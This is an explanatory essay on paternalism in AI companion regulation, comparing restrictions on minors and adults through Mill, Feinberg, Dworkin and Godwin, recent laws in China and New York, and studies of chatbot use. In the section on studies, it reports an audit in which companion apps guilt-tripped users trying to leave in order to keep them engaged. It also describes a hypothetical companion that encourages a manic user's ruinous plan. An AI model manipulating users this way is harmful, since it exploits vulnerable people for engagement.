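# Paternalism in AI policy for children and adults: when to restrict access and when to allow experimentation

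## What paternalism is and which AI rules count as paternalistic

Paternalism is interference with a person, against or regardless of their will, for their own good. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers pay into a pension are the usual examples. In AI policy, the issue has become pressing because of AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend, partner or confidant. A 15-year-old and a 35-year-old might both want to talk to the same companion every night.

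Several governments now restrict the AI features that companies can offer minors, with few or no restrictions for adults. Since 15 July 2026, China has forbidden companies to offer virtual companions or romantic partners to anyone under 18, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). New York has a narrower law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will prohibit a dozen companion features in conversations with anyone under 18, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Adults in New York will still have those features after an age check. More rules may follow. Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that nearly 100 chatbot safety bills had been introduced in the states by August.

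### The three parts of the definition

The philosophical debate starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's Liberty Principle allows society to use power over people against their will only to stop them from harming others. Their own good, whether bodily or moral, does not justify it. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism towards Children*, treats paternalism as what Mill opposed and identifies three components: some interference, some disregard for the person's will, and a benevolent reason.

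All three are present when a government takes the companion away from the 15-year-old. The government interferes by removing an option. Grill points out that this counts as interference even for people who have no use for the option, since stopping a person with no interest in smoking from smoking, for that person's own good, would still be an imposition. The government also disregards the will of a user who wants the nightly conversation. Philosophers disagree about users who have no view either way. Some require that the interference go against the person's will, others only that it proceed without regard to it. The wider reading fits legislation better, because a statute covers millions of people who have never expressed a preference. Hochul gave the benevolent reason when she spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped", as Gioino (2026) reports in *'As New York’s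 mom Governor, I’m taking action'*.

A ban is still paternalistic towards the 15-year-old if a parent approves of it. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012), a survey of the concept, calls such approval proxy consent, because it comes from a guardian rather than the person whose liberty is at stake.

Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is narrower in one respect. He holds that X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, without Y's consent, and *only because* X believes this will promote Y's welfare, interests, values or good. Few AI rules meet the last condition. The Chinese official who presented the companion rules cited national security and the public interest as well as minors' mental well-being, so on a strict reading of Dworkin the Chinese ban is not paternalistic. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition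 is too strong.

Grill's 2012 survey describes a way to handle policies that have several reasons behind them, which is to apply the label "paternalistic" to the reasons instead of to whole policies. A drink-driving law protects both the drunk driver and everyone else on the road, and only the first reason is paternalistic. The same approach works for chatbot rules. A rule against generating sexual abuse material has strong support even without considering the user's own good, because the material harms other minors. A rule against a chatbot acting like a friend has very little support apart from the user's own good. Paternalistic reasons aren't necessarily bad, but rules that depend on them need a particular kind of defence.

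### Hard and soft, direct and indirect

Soft paternalism interferes with a choice that is substantially involuntary, for example because of ignorance, manipulation or a passing crisis, while hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed, competent and voluntary. Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows the danger, but if he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go.

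If the law requires the company to suspend the companion's role-play and show a helpline while the 35-year-old is in a suicidal crisis, that is soft paternalism. If the state bans the companion for a calm 35-year-old who knows it is software, has read about the risk of dependence and prefers it anyway, that is hard paternalism. The distinction doesn't depend on severity, although some economists use "soft" to mean "mild", so a complete lockout during a crisis is soft and a small tax meant to discourage well-informed adults from subscribing is hard.

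Most liberal philosophers accept soft paternalism and resist the hard kind, which makes it tempting to classify every unwelcome choice as involuntary. Grill warns against inferring that a choice is involuntary just because its consequences are bad. A legislator who reasons that nobody could freely want an artificial partner, and that the user's choice therefore cannot be free, has assumed the conclusion. Grill also rejects the view that all paternalism towards the young is soft, because the standard account, Joel Feinberg's, measures a person against their own undistorted state and not against a general norm of good sense. On that account, an impulsive 15-year-old's choice can still be their own.

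A paternalistic rule can also restrict one party to protect another. A school that punishes a pupil for opening a companion app restricts the pupil directly, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for the company and none for the user. Dworkin calls this indirect form "impure" paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. The ban is still paternalistic because informed smokers consent to the risk. A ban on air pollution is not paternalistic, because the people breathing the air have not consented.

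Consent therefore separates indirect paternalism from ordinary consumer protection, and one statute can contain both. New York forbids outputs that present the chatbot to minors as human. This rule needs no paternalist defence, because a deceived user has not agreed to the deception. The same law bars the chatbot from using what a minor said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. This second rule can be paternalistic, because a 15-year-old who understands what the companion is might still want it to remember what they said the night before.

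### What a measure can do to the user

Governments can pursue the same protective aim with measures that restrict users to very different degrees. Some measures are milder than the Chinese and New York bans. In 2025, New York lawmakers required companies to disclose that their AI companions are not human (WSKG, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers*, 2025). California's law of September 2026 requires chatbot developers to publish annual child safety risk assessments and undergo independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). For social media, a US House subcommittee set aside a ban for young people and advanced a parental consent requirement instead (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

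| Measure | What happens to the 15-year-old | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Loses the companion, whatever the family thinks | China, 2026 |
| Ban on certain features | Keeps a chatbot that cannot act as a friend | New York, 2026 |
| Parental consent | Has access if a parent agrees | US House bill on social media |
| Default setting | Finds companion mode off and can turn it on | Hypothetical |
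| Warning | Keeps everything and learns a fact | New York, 2025 |
| Duty on the company | Keeps access, perhaps to an altered product | California, 2026 |

The two bans interfere with choice by any account, and so does a consent rule when the parent refuses. Defaults and warnings are harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such measures nudges because they steer people without forbidding any option or significantly changing its price. They regard benevolent nudging as a form of paternalism. Grill replies that if a nudge interferes with nothing, it is benevolence and not paternalism. Mill likewise had no objection to persuasion, even when unwelcome. The practical test for a default is how easily the user can change it. If the 15-year-old can switch on a companion mode with one tap, the choice is still theirs, but requiring an identity check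 and a week's delay comes close to a ban.

A duty on the company does not by itself restrict any user, but the company's response might. A developer might redesign the product to make it safer for everyone, or might block young users because audits would cost more than those users bring in. A 15-year-old who is blocked has no more access than under a total ban, even though no legislature voted for one.

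### Companions and general-purpose assistants

The usual examples of AI companions are dedicated products such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini handle many tasks, including homework, search and writing. Companions differ in their design, which Just Security describes as built around emotional attachment. New York's list of barred features suggests how developers build that attachment: the chatbot implies that it has feelings, claims a relationship with the user, asks unprompted about the user's emotions and recalls what the user confided earlier.

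An assistant can do most of this too, and users can turn one into a companion without changing any settings. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who practises sample test questions with a chatbot. When he was afraid of failing a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

China, California and New York differ on which AI systems their rules cover. China's rules cover services that simulate human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but exclude uses such as customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that California's 2025 companion law goes by capability, covering systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and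 can meet a user's social needs. New York's new law is the broadest, covering any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT even when it is explaining algebra. The law exempts customer service, workplace systems and tools confined to a narrow task.

The Business Council of New York State objected in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because the bill removes features, not chatbots. But those features include flattery, outputs framed as personal opinions and memory of personal matters, and an ordinary assistant does all of these things in passing. A company that cannot reliably remove them has a reason to turn minors away. Every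 definition has a drawback here, since one based on design misses the adolescent confiding in ChatGPT and one based on capability includes the homework tool.

Survey figures also depend on where the boundary is drawn. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Its report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 64% used chatbots. It found that 57% had used them to search for information and 54% for schoolwork, compared with 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. In that survey, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 used chatbots. Among respondents who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it,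 or about 32% of the whole sample. They most often named ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, as their main AI tool.

The best-known figure for AI companion use comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which also reported that about half of adolescents used them regularly. "Nearly three in four" is more than the share Pew found using chatbots of any kind a few months later, so the two surveys cannot have measured the same thing. But CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives Common Sense's figure for emotional support as 12%, the same as Pew's.

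The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, found a much higher share. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of its respondents used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That question combines several uses, and the 5,500 students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the foundation's own programme, so the result is a poor guide to the country. A reasonable estimate is that one adolescent in eight had turned to a chatbot for emotional support by 2025. The 2026 figures may reflect real growth, a broader question, or both.

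### The same risk for two users

Adults can come to depend on a companion too. Just Security argues that American regulators should treat emotional dependency as a material risk across all generations, and China's rules give extra protection to elderly users as well as minors. Suppose the nightly conversations carry the same chance of the same degree of dependence for both users. The size of that risk then can't justify treating them differently, but the three components of paternalism suggest other possible justifications. The interference may burden the adolescent less than the adult. The adolescent's will may have a weaker claim to respect. Or an equal degree of dependence may do more damage to the good of someone still growing up.

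Grill holds that the young have a will that others must respect, but that interfering with them is justified more often than interfering with adults, because they are typically less prudent and some restrictions harm them less. Others would put more weight on the will, or on the years of development still ahead. All of them need to explain whether the same risk can justify a restriction for a child but not for an adult.

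## Why adults are left free to risk harming themselves

A government's case for treating the 15-year-old and the 35-year-old differently depends partly on its reason for leaving the 35-year-old alone. Without a good one, it could treat them equally by taking the companion away from both. Philosophers have offered at least five arguments against hard paternalism towards adults. The arguments start from different premises, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

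### Five arguments against hard paternalism

The most familiar argument is that adults usually know their own good better than officials do. It assumes that people know more than legislators about their own circumstances and tastes, that they have a stronger motive to decide well, and that lives go better when the best-informed party decides. In *On Liberty*, Mill adds that even sound lessons from other people's experience may not fit a particular person, because customs suit "customary circumstances, and customary characters". A widower who works nights and a student with a dozen friends may get very different things from the same AI companion, and legislators can't write a statute that distinguishes between them.

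The claim about information is the weak point because it has many exceptions. People underrate distant risks, and they know less about a new product than its manufacturer does. Dworkin argued in 1972 that utilitarian reasoning of this kind supports only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban on it. Good evidence that most people misjudge a particular choice could overturn the presumption for that choice.

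Joel Feinberg argues that a person's life belongs to that person, and that authority over something includes authority to make mistakes with it. His argument therefore does not depend on adults choosing well. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, compares the individual to a sovereign state, on whose territory interference is a trespass even when it succeeds. He took the comparison from Mill's political metaphors, although Mill said that he relied on consequences alone. In his later work Feinberg went further and wrote that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept", a line discussed in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005). On that view, the size of the harm and the degree of coercion make no difference.

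This authority includes choices the person may later regret. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, gives the example of young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. For Feinberg, the later regret gives the state no ground to interfere now. By the same reasoning, a 35-year-old is free to spend ten years with an AI companion, even if at 45 they will wish they had given it up.

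Arneson denies that the right Feinberg defends is absolute. Any right protects an interest, and an infringement may damage that interest badly or hardly at all. A seat-belt law takes away very little of a driver's control over their life, while a theocracy that dictates every important choice takes away nearly all of it. Where the good at stake is enormous and the intrusion tiny, Arneson calls the refusal to weigh them "fanaticism". Feinberg was less strict outside the criminal law, and accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. He could presumably have accepted a tax on AI companion subscriptions too. On Arneson's view, the right is strong, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Even so, it is a serious obstacle to banning AI companions, because taking away a relationship someone has chosen is a much greater intrusion than making them wear a seat belt.

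In his third chapter, Mill gives a different argument, about what people learn by choosing. He defends "experiments of living" on two grounds. The first is that judgement, self-control and even moral preference develop only with use, as muscles do, so people who merely follow custom get no practice. Feinberg similarly warns that adults will in time become like children if the state treats them as children. The second is that everyone else learns from the results. Mill concedes that few experiments improve on established practice, but thinks society would stagnate without those few.

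In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill considers an opponent's objection that laws against gambling or drunkenness prevent no new experiments, because people have tried these things and regretted them since the beginning of the world. Whatever its merits for gambling, this argument does little to justify restricting AI companions. Nobody has yet lived from 30 to 60 with one, so legislators have no settled experience to base a law on.

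The argument from experiments still has gaps. A state can forbid one dangerous option and leave people thousands of others to practise on. Some experiments also weaken the faculties they are supposed to train, or become hard to stop. The public benefits only if people can see the results, but conversations with an AI companion are private and the company holds the records. If adult experimentation is valuable partly because others learn from it, that is a reason both to leave adults free and to make companies share data with researchers.

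The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. In their view, a paternalist acts on the judgement that another adult cannot be trusted with a decision that is properly theirs. Adults owe it to one another to treat each other as equals who can run their own lives, and a paternalist fails to do this. Paternalism is insulting even if the interference works and leaves the person no worse off. This explains why adults complain of being treated like children.

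But a paternalistic rule need not rank anyone below anyone else. Legislators who pass a seat-belt law must obey it too. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist defence of such laws: people who know that they give too little weight to future benefits might all agree to a rule that corrects for it. A ban on AI companions would be harder to defend this way. Most legislators probably don't want one, so they would be judging other people's choice of company while giving up nothing themselves.

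The last argument, which Mill thought the strongest, is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, the odds are that "it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". A majority legislating against harm to itself knows its own interests, but a majority legislating for the good of a minority has only an opinion about what that good is, and often it simply enforces its own preferences. Mill's examples include the Spanish ban on all worship except Catholic worship, Puritan campaigns against music and theatre, and the laws against alcohol in nearly half of the United States. He noted that the alcohol laws restricted sellers but were aimed at drinkers. He also complained that campaigners would prohibit things they admitted were innocent in order to reach the thing they condemned. A law on AI companions that is broad enough to cover homework help is open to the same complaint.

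But many countries have required helmets and seat belts for decades without regulating religion or the theatre. Dworkin points out that if legislators can identify when paternalism does more good than harm, they can write those conditions into the rule. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism when it meets seven conditions, lists the slippery slope as one of four standard objections that a defender has to answer. The risk of misuse is low for a narrow safety rule backed by good evidence, but much higher for a rule about whom or what an adult may love.

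### The challenge from behavioural science

Psychologists and economists have collected much evidence that adults choose badly by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein responded by proposing nudges. For example, many employees who want a pension never get round to joining the scheme. When employers enrol them automatically and let them leave, saving rises. Thaler and Sunstein add that somebody has to arrange the options, so a designer cannot avoid influencing the choice. They also restrict nudges to helping people reach goals they already have. On these principles, a companion app could end conversations at midnight unless the user changes the setting.

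Critics object that many nudges depend on the weakness they are meant to correct, since employees who stay in a pension scheme out of inertia have not learned to plan. Other critics dislike influence that people don't notice. Dworkin reports a study of end-of-life care that partly answers this objection. A default kept its effect even when researchers told people it had been chosen because defaults usually work. He also reports experiments in which people's politics affected which nudges they thought manipulative. Respondents on the left tended to support a nudge when it was illustrated with a liberal cause and oppose it when the cause was conservative, and respondents on the right did the reverse. The worry about misuse of state power therefore applies to mild measures as well as bans.

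The philosopher Sarah Conly draws a more radical conclusion in *Against Autonomy* (2012). As Grill reports her argument, we exempt adults from interference because we presume they are rational, but behavioural research shows that this presumption is mistaken, so the exemption has no basis. Since adults are not much more rational than children, she concludes, we should treat them more like children. Applied to AI, this would remove the difference between the two users by restricting the adult as well.

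Conly's argument most weakens the claim that adults know their own good best. It also weakens the charge that paternalism is insulting, since a low opinion of everyone's reasoning, including one's own, singles nobody out. It has less effect on the other arguments. Feinberg holds that people have authority over their own lives whether or not they use it wisely. Mill's worry about the state may even become stronger, because legislators have the same biases as everyone else.

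Grill's reply is that respect for adults may never have required much rationality. Mill also valued individuality and self-creation, which flourish when people make their own decisions, perhaps even when they deliberate poorly. So the research might show that what we have good reason to respect in adults is more modest than we believed, without showing that we have less reason to respect it. This seems right as a defence of the general exemption, but it does not protect every choice. Where researchers have identified a specific and predictable error, such as saving too little, a state may still have a case for correcting it. And if an adult with modest powers of reasoning deserves respect, it becomes harder to deny a 15-year-old the same respect on the ground that their reasoning is modest.

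### What is known about chatbots and adults

If chatbots reliably made adults worse off in ways they did not foresee, the presumption that adults choose well would be weak here. The largest experiment comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

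On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of the chatbot's effect, because the trial had no group without one and the season could explain both. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, depended on the chatbot more and reported more problematic use. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores but did not assign people to heavy or light use, so they cannot tell whether long conversations made people lonelier or whether people who were becoming lonelier talked for longer. "Heavy" use is also relative here, since participants averaged about five minutes a day and the most active averaged under 28.

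The randomised comparisons are more informative, and they give mixed evidence on whether human-like chatbots cause harm. After allowing for time spent, participants who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used plain text. Participants who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations, like those people have with a homework or office assistant, were associated with greater dependence. The trial does not support banning companion features to protect adults. It also does not show that companions are safe, because 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion app and the trial lasted only four weeks.

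*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and people who had chosen companions for themselves. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Users who scored high at the start tended to score high a year later, and those with high scores at the second survey had lower well-being. Less time with other people in person explained most of the link.

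The effects were small. On a standardised scale, a one-unit increase in how intensively people used chatbots at the start was associated, through continued use, with a drop of about 0.03 in later well-being. Initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers measured continued use, time with other people and well-being in the same second survey, so a person whose life was going badly might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot afterwards. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests many users can quit. However, nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

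*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites two further studies. In a 21-day randomised trial, 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But an audit of six major companion apps found that five used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye, including appeals to guilt and the fear of missing out, and that these tactics increased engagement. An adult who stays because a chatbot has made them feel guilty is not making the free choice that the five arguments protect.

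The main source on acute crises is OpenAI's own monitoring. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, with some overlap, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

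These figures show that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the crises, because OpenAI gave no comparable rate for people who don't use it. It also published no separate figures for adults, and warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the estimates considerably. Still, of every 10,000 users in a week, around seven may have been manic or psychotic and 15 may have been planning suicide. The case for leaving adults alone does not apply to many of those users while they are typing.

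### Mania and considered preference

Suppose two 35-year-olds use the same AI companion app for five hours a night. One is in a manic episode and has hardly slept for four days, and the companion has been encouraging a plan to empty their savings account and start a new life abroad. The other has lived alone for years and has tried dating and clubs. They have read about the risk of dependence and, after thinking it over, prefer an evening with the companion.

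Feinberg lists five things that can make a choice less than voluntary: a lack of basic competence, coercion, manipulation, ignorance, and circumstances that temporarily distort judgement. Mania is clearly distorting the first user's judgement temporarily, since they would not make this plan when well. The lonely user's choice has none of the five defects, provided the app is honest with them. Loneliness might count as a distorting circumstance in the week after a bereavement, but not after ten years, because by then there is no undistorted state to compare it with.

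Feinberg also requires a choice to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse. Emptying a savings account could be ruinous and permanent, so even mild doubts about the manic user's state would justify a delay. Any harm from spending evenings with a chatbot builds slowly, and the user can stop, so an ordinary, reasonably informed decision is voluntary enough.

| Measure | Does soft paternalism permit it for the manic user? | Does soft paternalism permit it for the lonely user? |
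|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of what the companion is and of known risks | Yes, but missing information is not the main problem | Yes, since it removes ignorance |
| Ban on manipulative goodbyes | Yes | Yes, since manipulation makes staying less voluntary |
| Crisis response, such as a helpline and a pause in role-play | Yes, until the episode passes | Only if signs of crisis appear |
| Time limit that the user sets | Yes, including holding them to a limit they set when well | Yes, and the user's consent means it is hardly paternalism at all |
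| Permanent time limit or ban that the state imposes | No, because the episode will end | No, this is hard paternalism |

The time limit that users set for themselves draws on the authority that Feinberg defends. Arneson notes that this authority includes the power to bind oneself, so a past voluntary choice can rightfully restrict a present one. Someone with bipolar disorder could, while well, ask the app to cut them off at midnight and to refuse any change to that limit for 48 hours. When the app enforces the limit during an episode, it carries out the user's own decision. A limit that the user could lift with one tap would be useless here, so the user has to agree to the delay too.

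A company has only text to tell the two users apart. OpenAI acknowledges that a test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that seven users in 10,000 are manic or psychotic, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about six users in crisis and about 100 who are not. Locking all of them out would override the choices of roughly 16 competent adults for every person it protected. Asking how the user is doing and offering a helpline would impose little on those 16. The less certain the company is, the lighter its first response should be, and it should keep stronger measures for people whose later messages confirm the danger.

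OpenAI's approach broadly fits this pattern. In October 2025 it described wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimated that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in such conversations. Those standards are partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the same responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

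### What companies let adults do

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out different approaches to adults and minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (16 September 2025). He wrote that some of the company's principles conflicted, including minors' safety and users' freedom. For adults he put freedom first, within "very broad bounds of safety". According to Quartz, the company's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults". An adult who asked for flirtatious talk would get it. ChatGPT should not tell anyone how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character does so.

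Feinberg's rising standard offers a defence of the suicide rule, which may look like an exception to adult freedom because a competent adult might make a considered decision to die. The harm is total and irreversible, and a chatbot has no good way to tell whether the person asking has reached a settled decision or is in a temporary crisis. Refusing to give instructions also restricts the user less than a law would, because a company that declines to help has not forbidden anything. The request for fiction carries less risk, although people can use a story as cover for a real request.

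Since then OpenAI has widened the gap between the two groups mainly by restricting minors. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that this version uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Adults keep a chatbot without those two restrictions, but they have not gained the "adult mode" OpenAI had discussed, which would have allowed erotic content after an age check. After repeated delays OpenAI left the project without a launch date, and in September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for adults, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had made the mode conditional on keeping minors out. To that extent the restriction on adults is not paternalistic towards them, because its purpose is to protect minors.

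Some critics think adults already have too much freedom. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the version for adolescents amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows which features do harm and can switch them off. In Elgan's view, OpenAI leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The profit motive is a good reason to distrust a company that appeals to its customers' freedom, but it does not show that adults would be better off without the features or want them removed.

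The objection has more force where a feature misleads people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who believed that the chatbot shared their emotions were more dependent on it by the end, although this finding was exploratory and the belief may not have been the cause. Adults who enjoy a chatbot's affectionate language while knowing it is a program are exercising the freedom that Altman described, but correcting an adult who acts on the mistaken belief that the program loves them is soft paternalism. OpenAI could meet much of Elgan's complaint without overriding anyone's choice by offering adults the adolescent version's restrictions as an optional setting.

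## Whether children's lesser capacities justify a different rule

Most people who would let a 35-year-old keep an AI companion would also let the state take one away from a 15-year-old. Their usual reason is that minors lack abilities that adults have. Mill thought this exception hardly needed stating. In *On Liberty*, he limits his Liberty Principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and excludes children and anyone else below the legal age of adulthood. He also excludes societies he considered backward, on the same ground, so claims that a group is too immature for freedom deserve careful scrutiny.

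Mill admitted that some adults run their lives no better than children do, but he would not let the state protect them from themselves. He argued that society had complete power over these people throughout their childhood, and has itself to blame if it let them grow up incapable of sensible conduct. On this argument, adults with a child's judgement are free because the period for raising them is over.

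### The argument from capacity

Philosophers in this debate usually write "children" for minors in general, apart from infants. Their standard argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Paternalism seriously wrongs a person only if that person has certain capacities.
2. Adults have those capacities.
3. Minors lack them.
4. Paternalism towards minors therefore needs less justification than paternalism towards adults.

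An argument for a different rule based on children's lesser capacities needs to specify which capacities it means. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, quotes Harry Brighouse's description of the paternalist as someone who believes that "morally relevant differences between adults and children" justify adult authority. The simplest candidate is the ability to judge one's own interests, which fits Mill's claim that adults usually know their own good best. For example, a 15-year-old who has never had a partner may have little idea of what an AI partner lacks.

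Geoffrey Scarre focused on a more specific ability, making systematic plans for one's own future. Grill reports that Scarre thought children as a class lack this ability, and that lacking it makes them irrational enough to justify a general system of paternalism. On this view, the 15-year-old decides about each evening's conversation separately, without considering how a thousand such evenings would fit into the next ten years.

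The philosopher Tamar Schapiro thinks the case for treating children differently should not rest on their lack of skill at making choices, because many adults lack that skill too. In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), she distinguishes the "proficiency argument", that children make bad choices, from the "attributability argument", that they do not yet make choices of their own at all. She defends the second, drawing on Kant. An adult can step back from an impulse and use settled principles to decide whether to act on it, and those principles make up a perspective that counts as the adult's will. A child has impulses but no settled perspective from which to accept or reject them. In this respect a child resembles a person in a depressive episode, who is not fully themselves. If Schapiro is right, a government that takes away the 15-year-old's AI companion frustrates a wish without overruling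 the child's will, which is still forming.

She uses play to extend this to older minors. Young children try out being different kinds of people in games, and adolescents do it more earnestly, by attaching themselves for a while to a celebrity, a political movement or a lover. She also accepts that children gain authority gradually, in one "domain of discretion" after another. So a 15-year-old might have the final say about clothes and hobbies but not yet about an AI companion.

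### Why the line is hard to draw

Each of these proposals has to exclude minors without also excluding many adults. The evidence on planning does not support a sharp division between the two groups. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, cites an experiment in which 74% of three-year-olds and 97% of five-year-olds correctly chose what they would need in an imagined future situation. Almost all minors can therefore think about their future. It is more plausible that they do it badly, but so do many adults. Grill imagines a spontaneous man who is absorbed by one interest after another and never forms a long-term plan, and few people would conclude that others may run his life for him.

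Schapiro's proposal has a similar problem. Schroeder points out that many people in their twenties or in a midlife crisis are "in search of themselves", yet nobody thinks the state may choose their friends. He also doubts that people gain authority over a whole domain of choices at once. His children could choose their own pyjamas at two, but years later they still chose badly whenever they were jealous of the colour the other was wearing. Similarly, a 15-year-old or a 35-year-old might make a considered choice about an AI companion on a Sunday afternoon and a poor one at two in the morning after a break-up.

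A stricter standard would exclude many adults too. Suppose a choice counts as a person's own only if it follows from moral principles they have thought out for themselves. Godwin notes that in a 20-year study by the psychologists Anne Colby and Lawrence Kohlberg, fewer than 10% of participants ever reasoned that way, even by age 36. If people only need to be able to give reasons for their moral judgements, even the youngest participants in the study qualified.

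Minors also have more ability than the argument assumes. Grill draws on the philosopher Amy Mullin, who argues that children under ten already have some autonomy in some parts of their lives. She says they can keep to a goal, control themselves while pursuing it, understand which actions help or hinder it, and feel confident of reaching it. The philosopher David Archard thinks many children have rationality, maturity and independence, the three usual elements of autonomy. He cites research suggesting that seven-year-olds can use information intelligently and that eleven-year-olds typically know as much political vocabulary as many adults.

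This evidence refutes the claim that children have no will of their own, but it is less useful for judging whether a child can make a particular decision. Discussing politics with a researcher is a calm task with no temptation. A child who does it well could still lack the self-control and experience of manipulation needed to deal with an AI companion that makes users feel guilty for leaving. Mullin's own claim covers only some areas of life. Her evidence and Archard's do, however, rule out a general presumption that a minor's choice counts for nothing.

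### Godwin's dilemma

Godwin argues that capacity does not justify a different rule for children, even if most minors have less of it than most adults. She defines paternalism narrowly, as benevolent force or coercion, and children as minors old enough to state their preferences in sentences. She asks how to treat an adult and a child who lack the same capacity.

In a case called Unhealthy Diet, two adults, Abby and Betsy, and two children, Cathy and Dorothy, all eat in a way that puts them at equal risk of illness. Mild coercion would make all four change their diet. An educational web page would be enough for Betsy and Dorothy, who have more self-control, but would do nothing for Abby and Cathy. If the deciding factor is childhood itself, the state may coerce Cathy and Dorothy but must leave both adults alone, although Dorothy does not need the coercion and Abby does. If the deciding factor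 is capacity, the state should give Betsy and Dorothy the web page, and any case for coercing Cathy applies equally to Abby. People who justify their treatment of children by capacity should accept this conclusion, but few of them want to coerce Abby.

Another of her cases, Infected Foot, has higher stakes. A 12-year-old and a 42-year-old arrive at a hospital with identical infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the numbers, what death is and how normal life with a prosthetic foot can be. Both still prefer antibiotics alone to losing the foot. The physician tells the 42-year-old that this is a poor choice but theirs to make, and tells the 12-year-old that a child's poor choice does not bind a doctor. The physician can't justify the difference by saying that adults judge their interests better, because by the physician's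 own standard this adult has judged them just as badly. The 42-year-old may be better at managing money or a career, but those abilities have not improved this decision.

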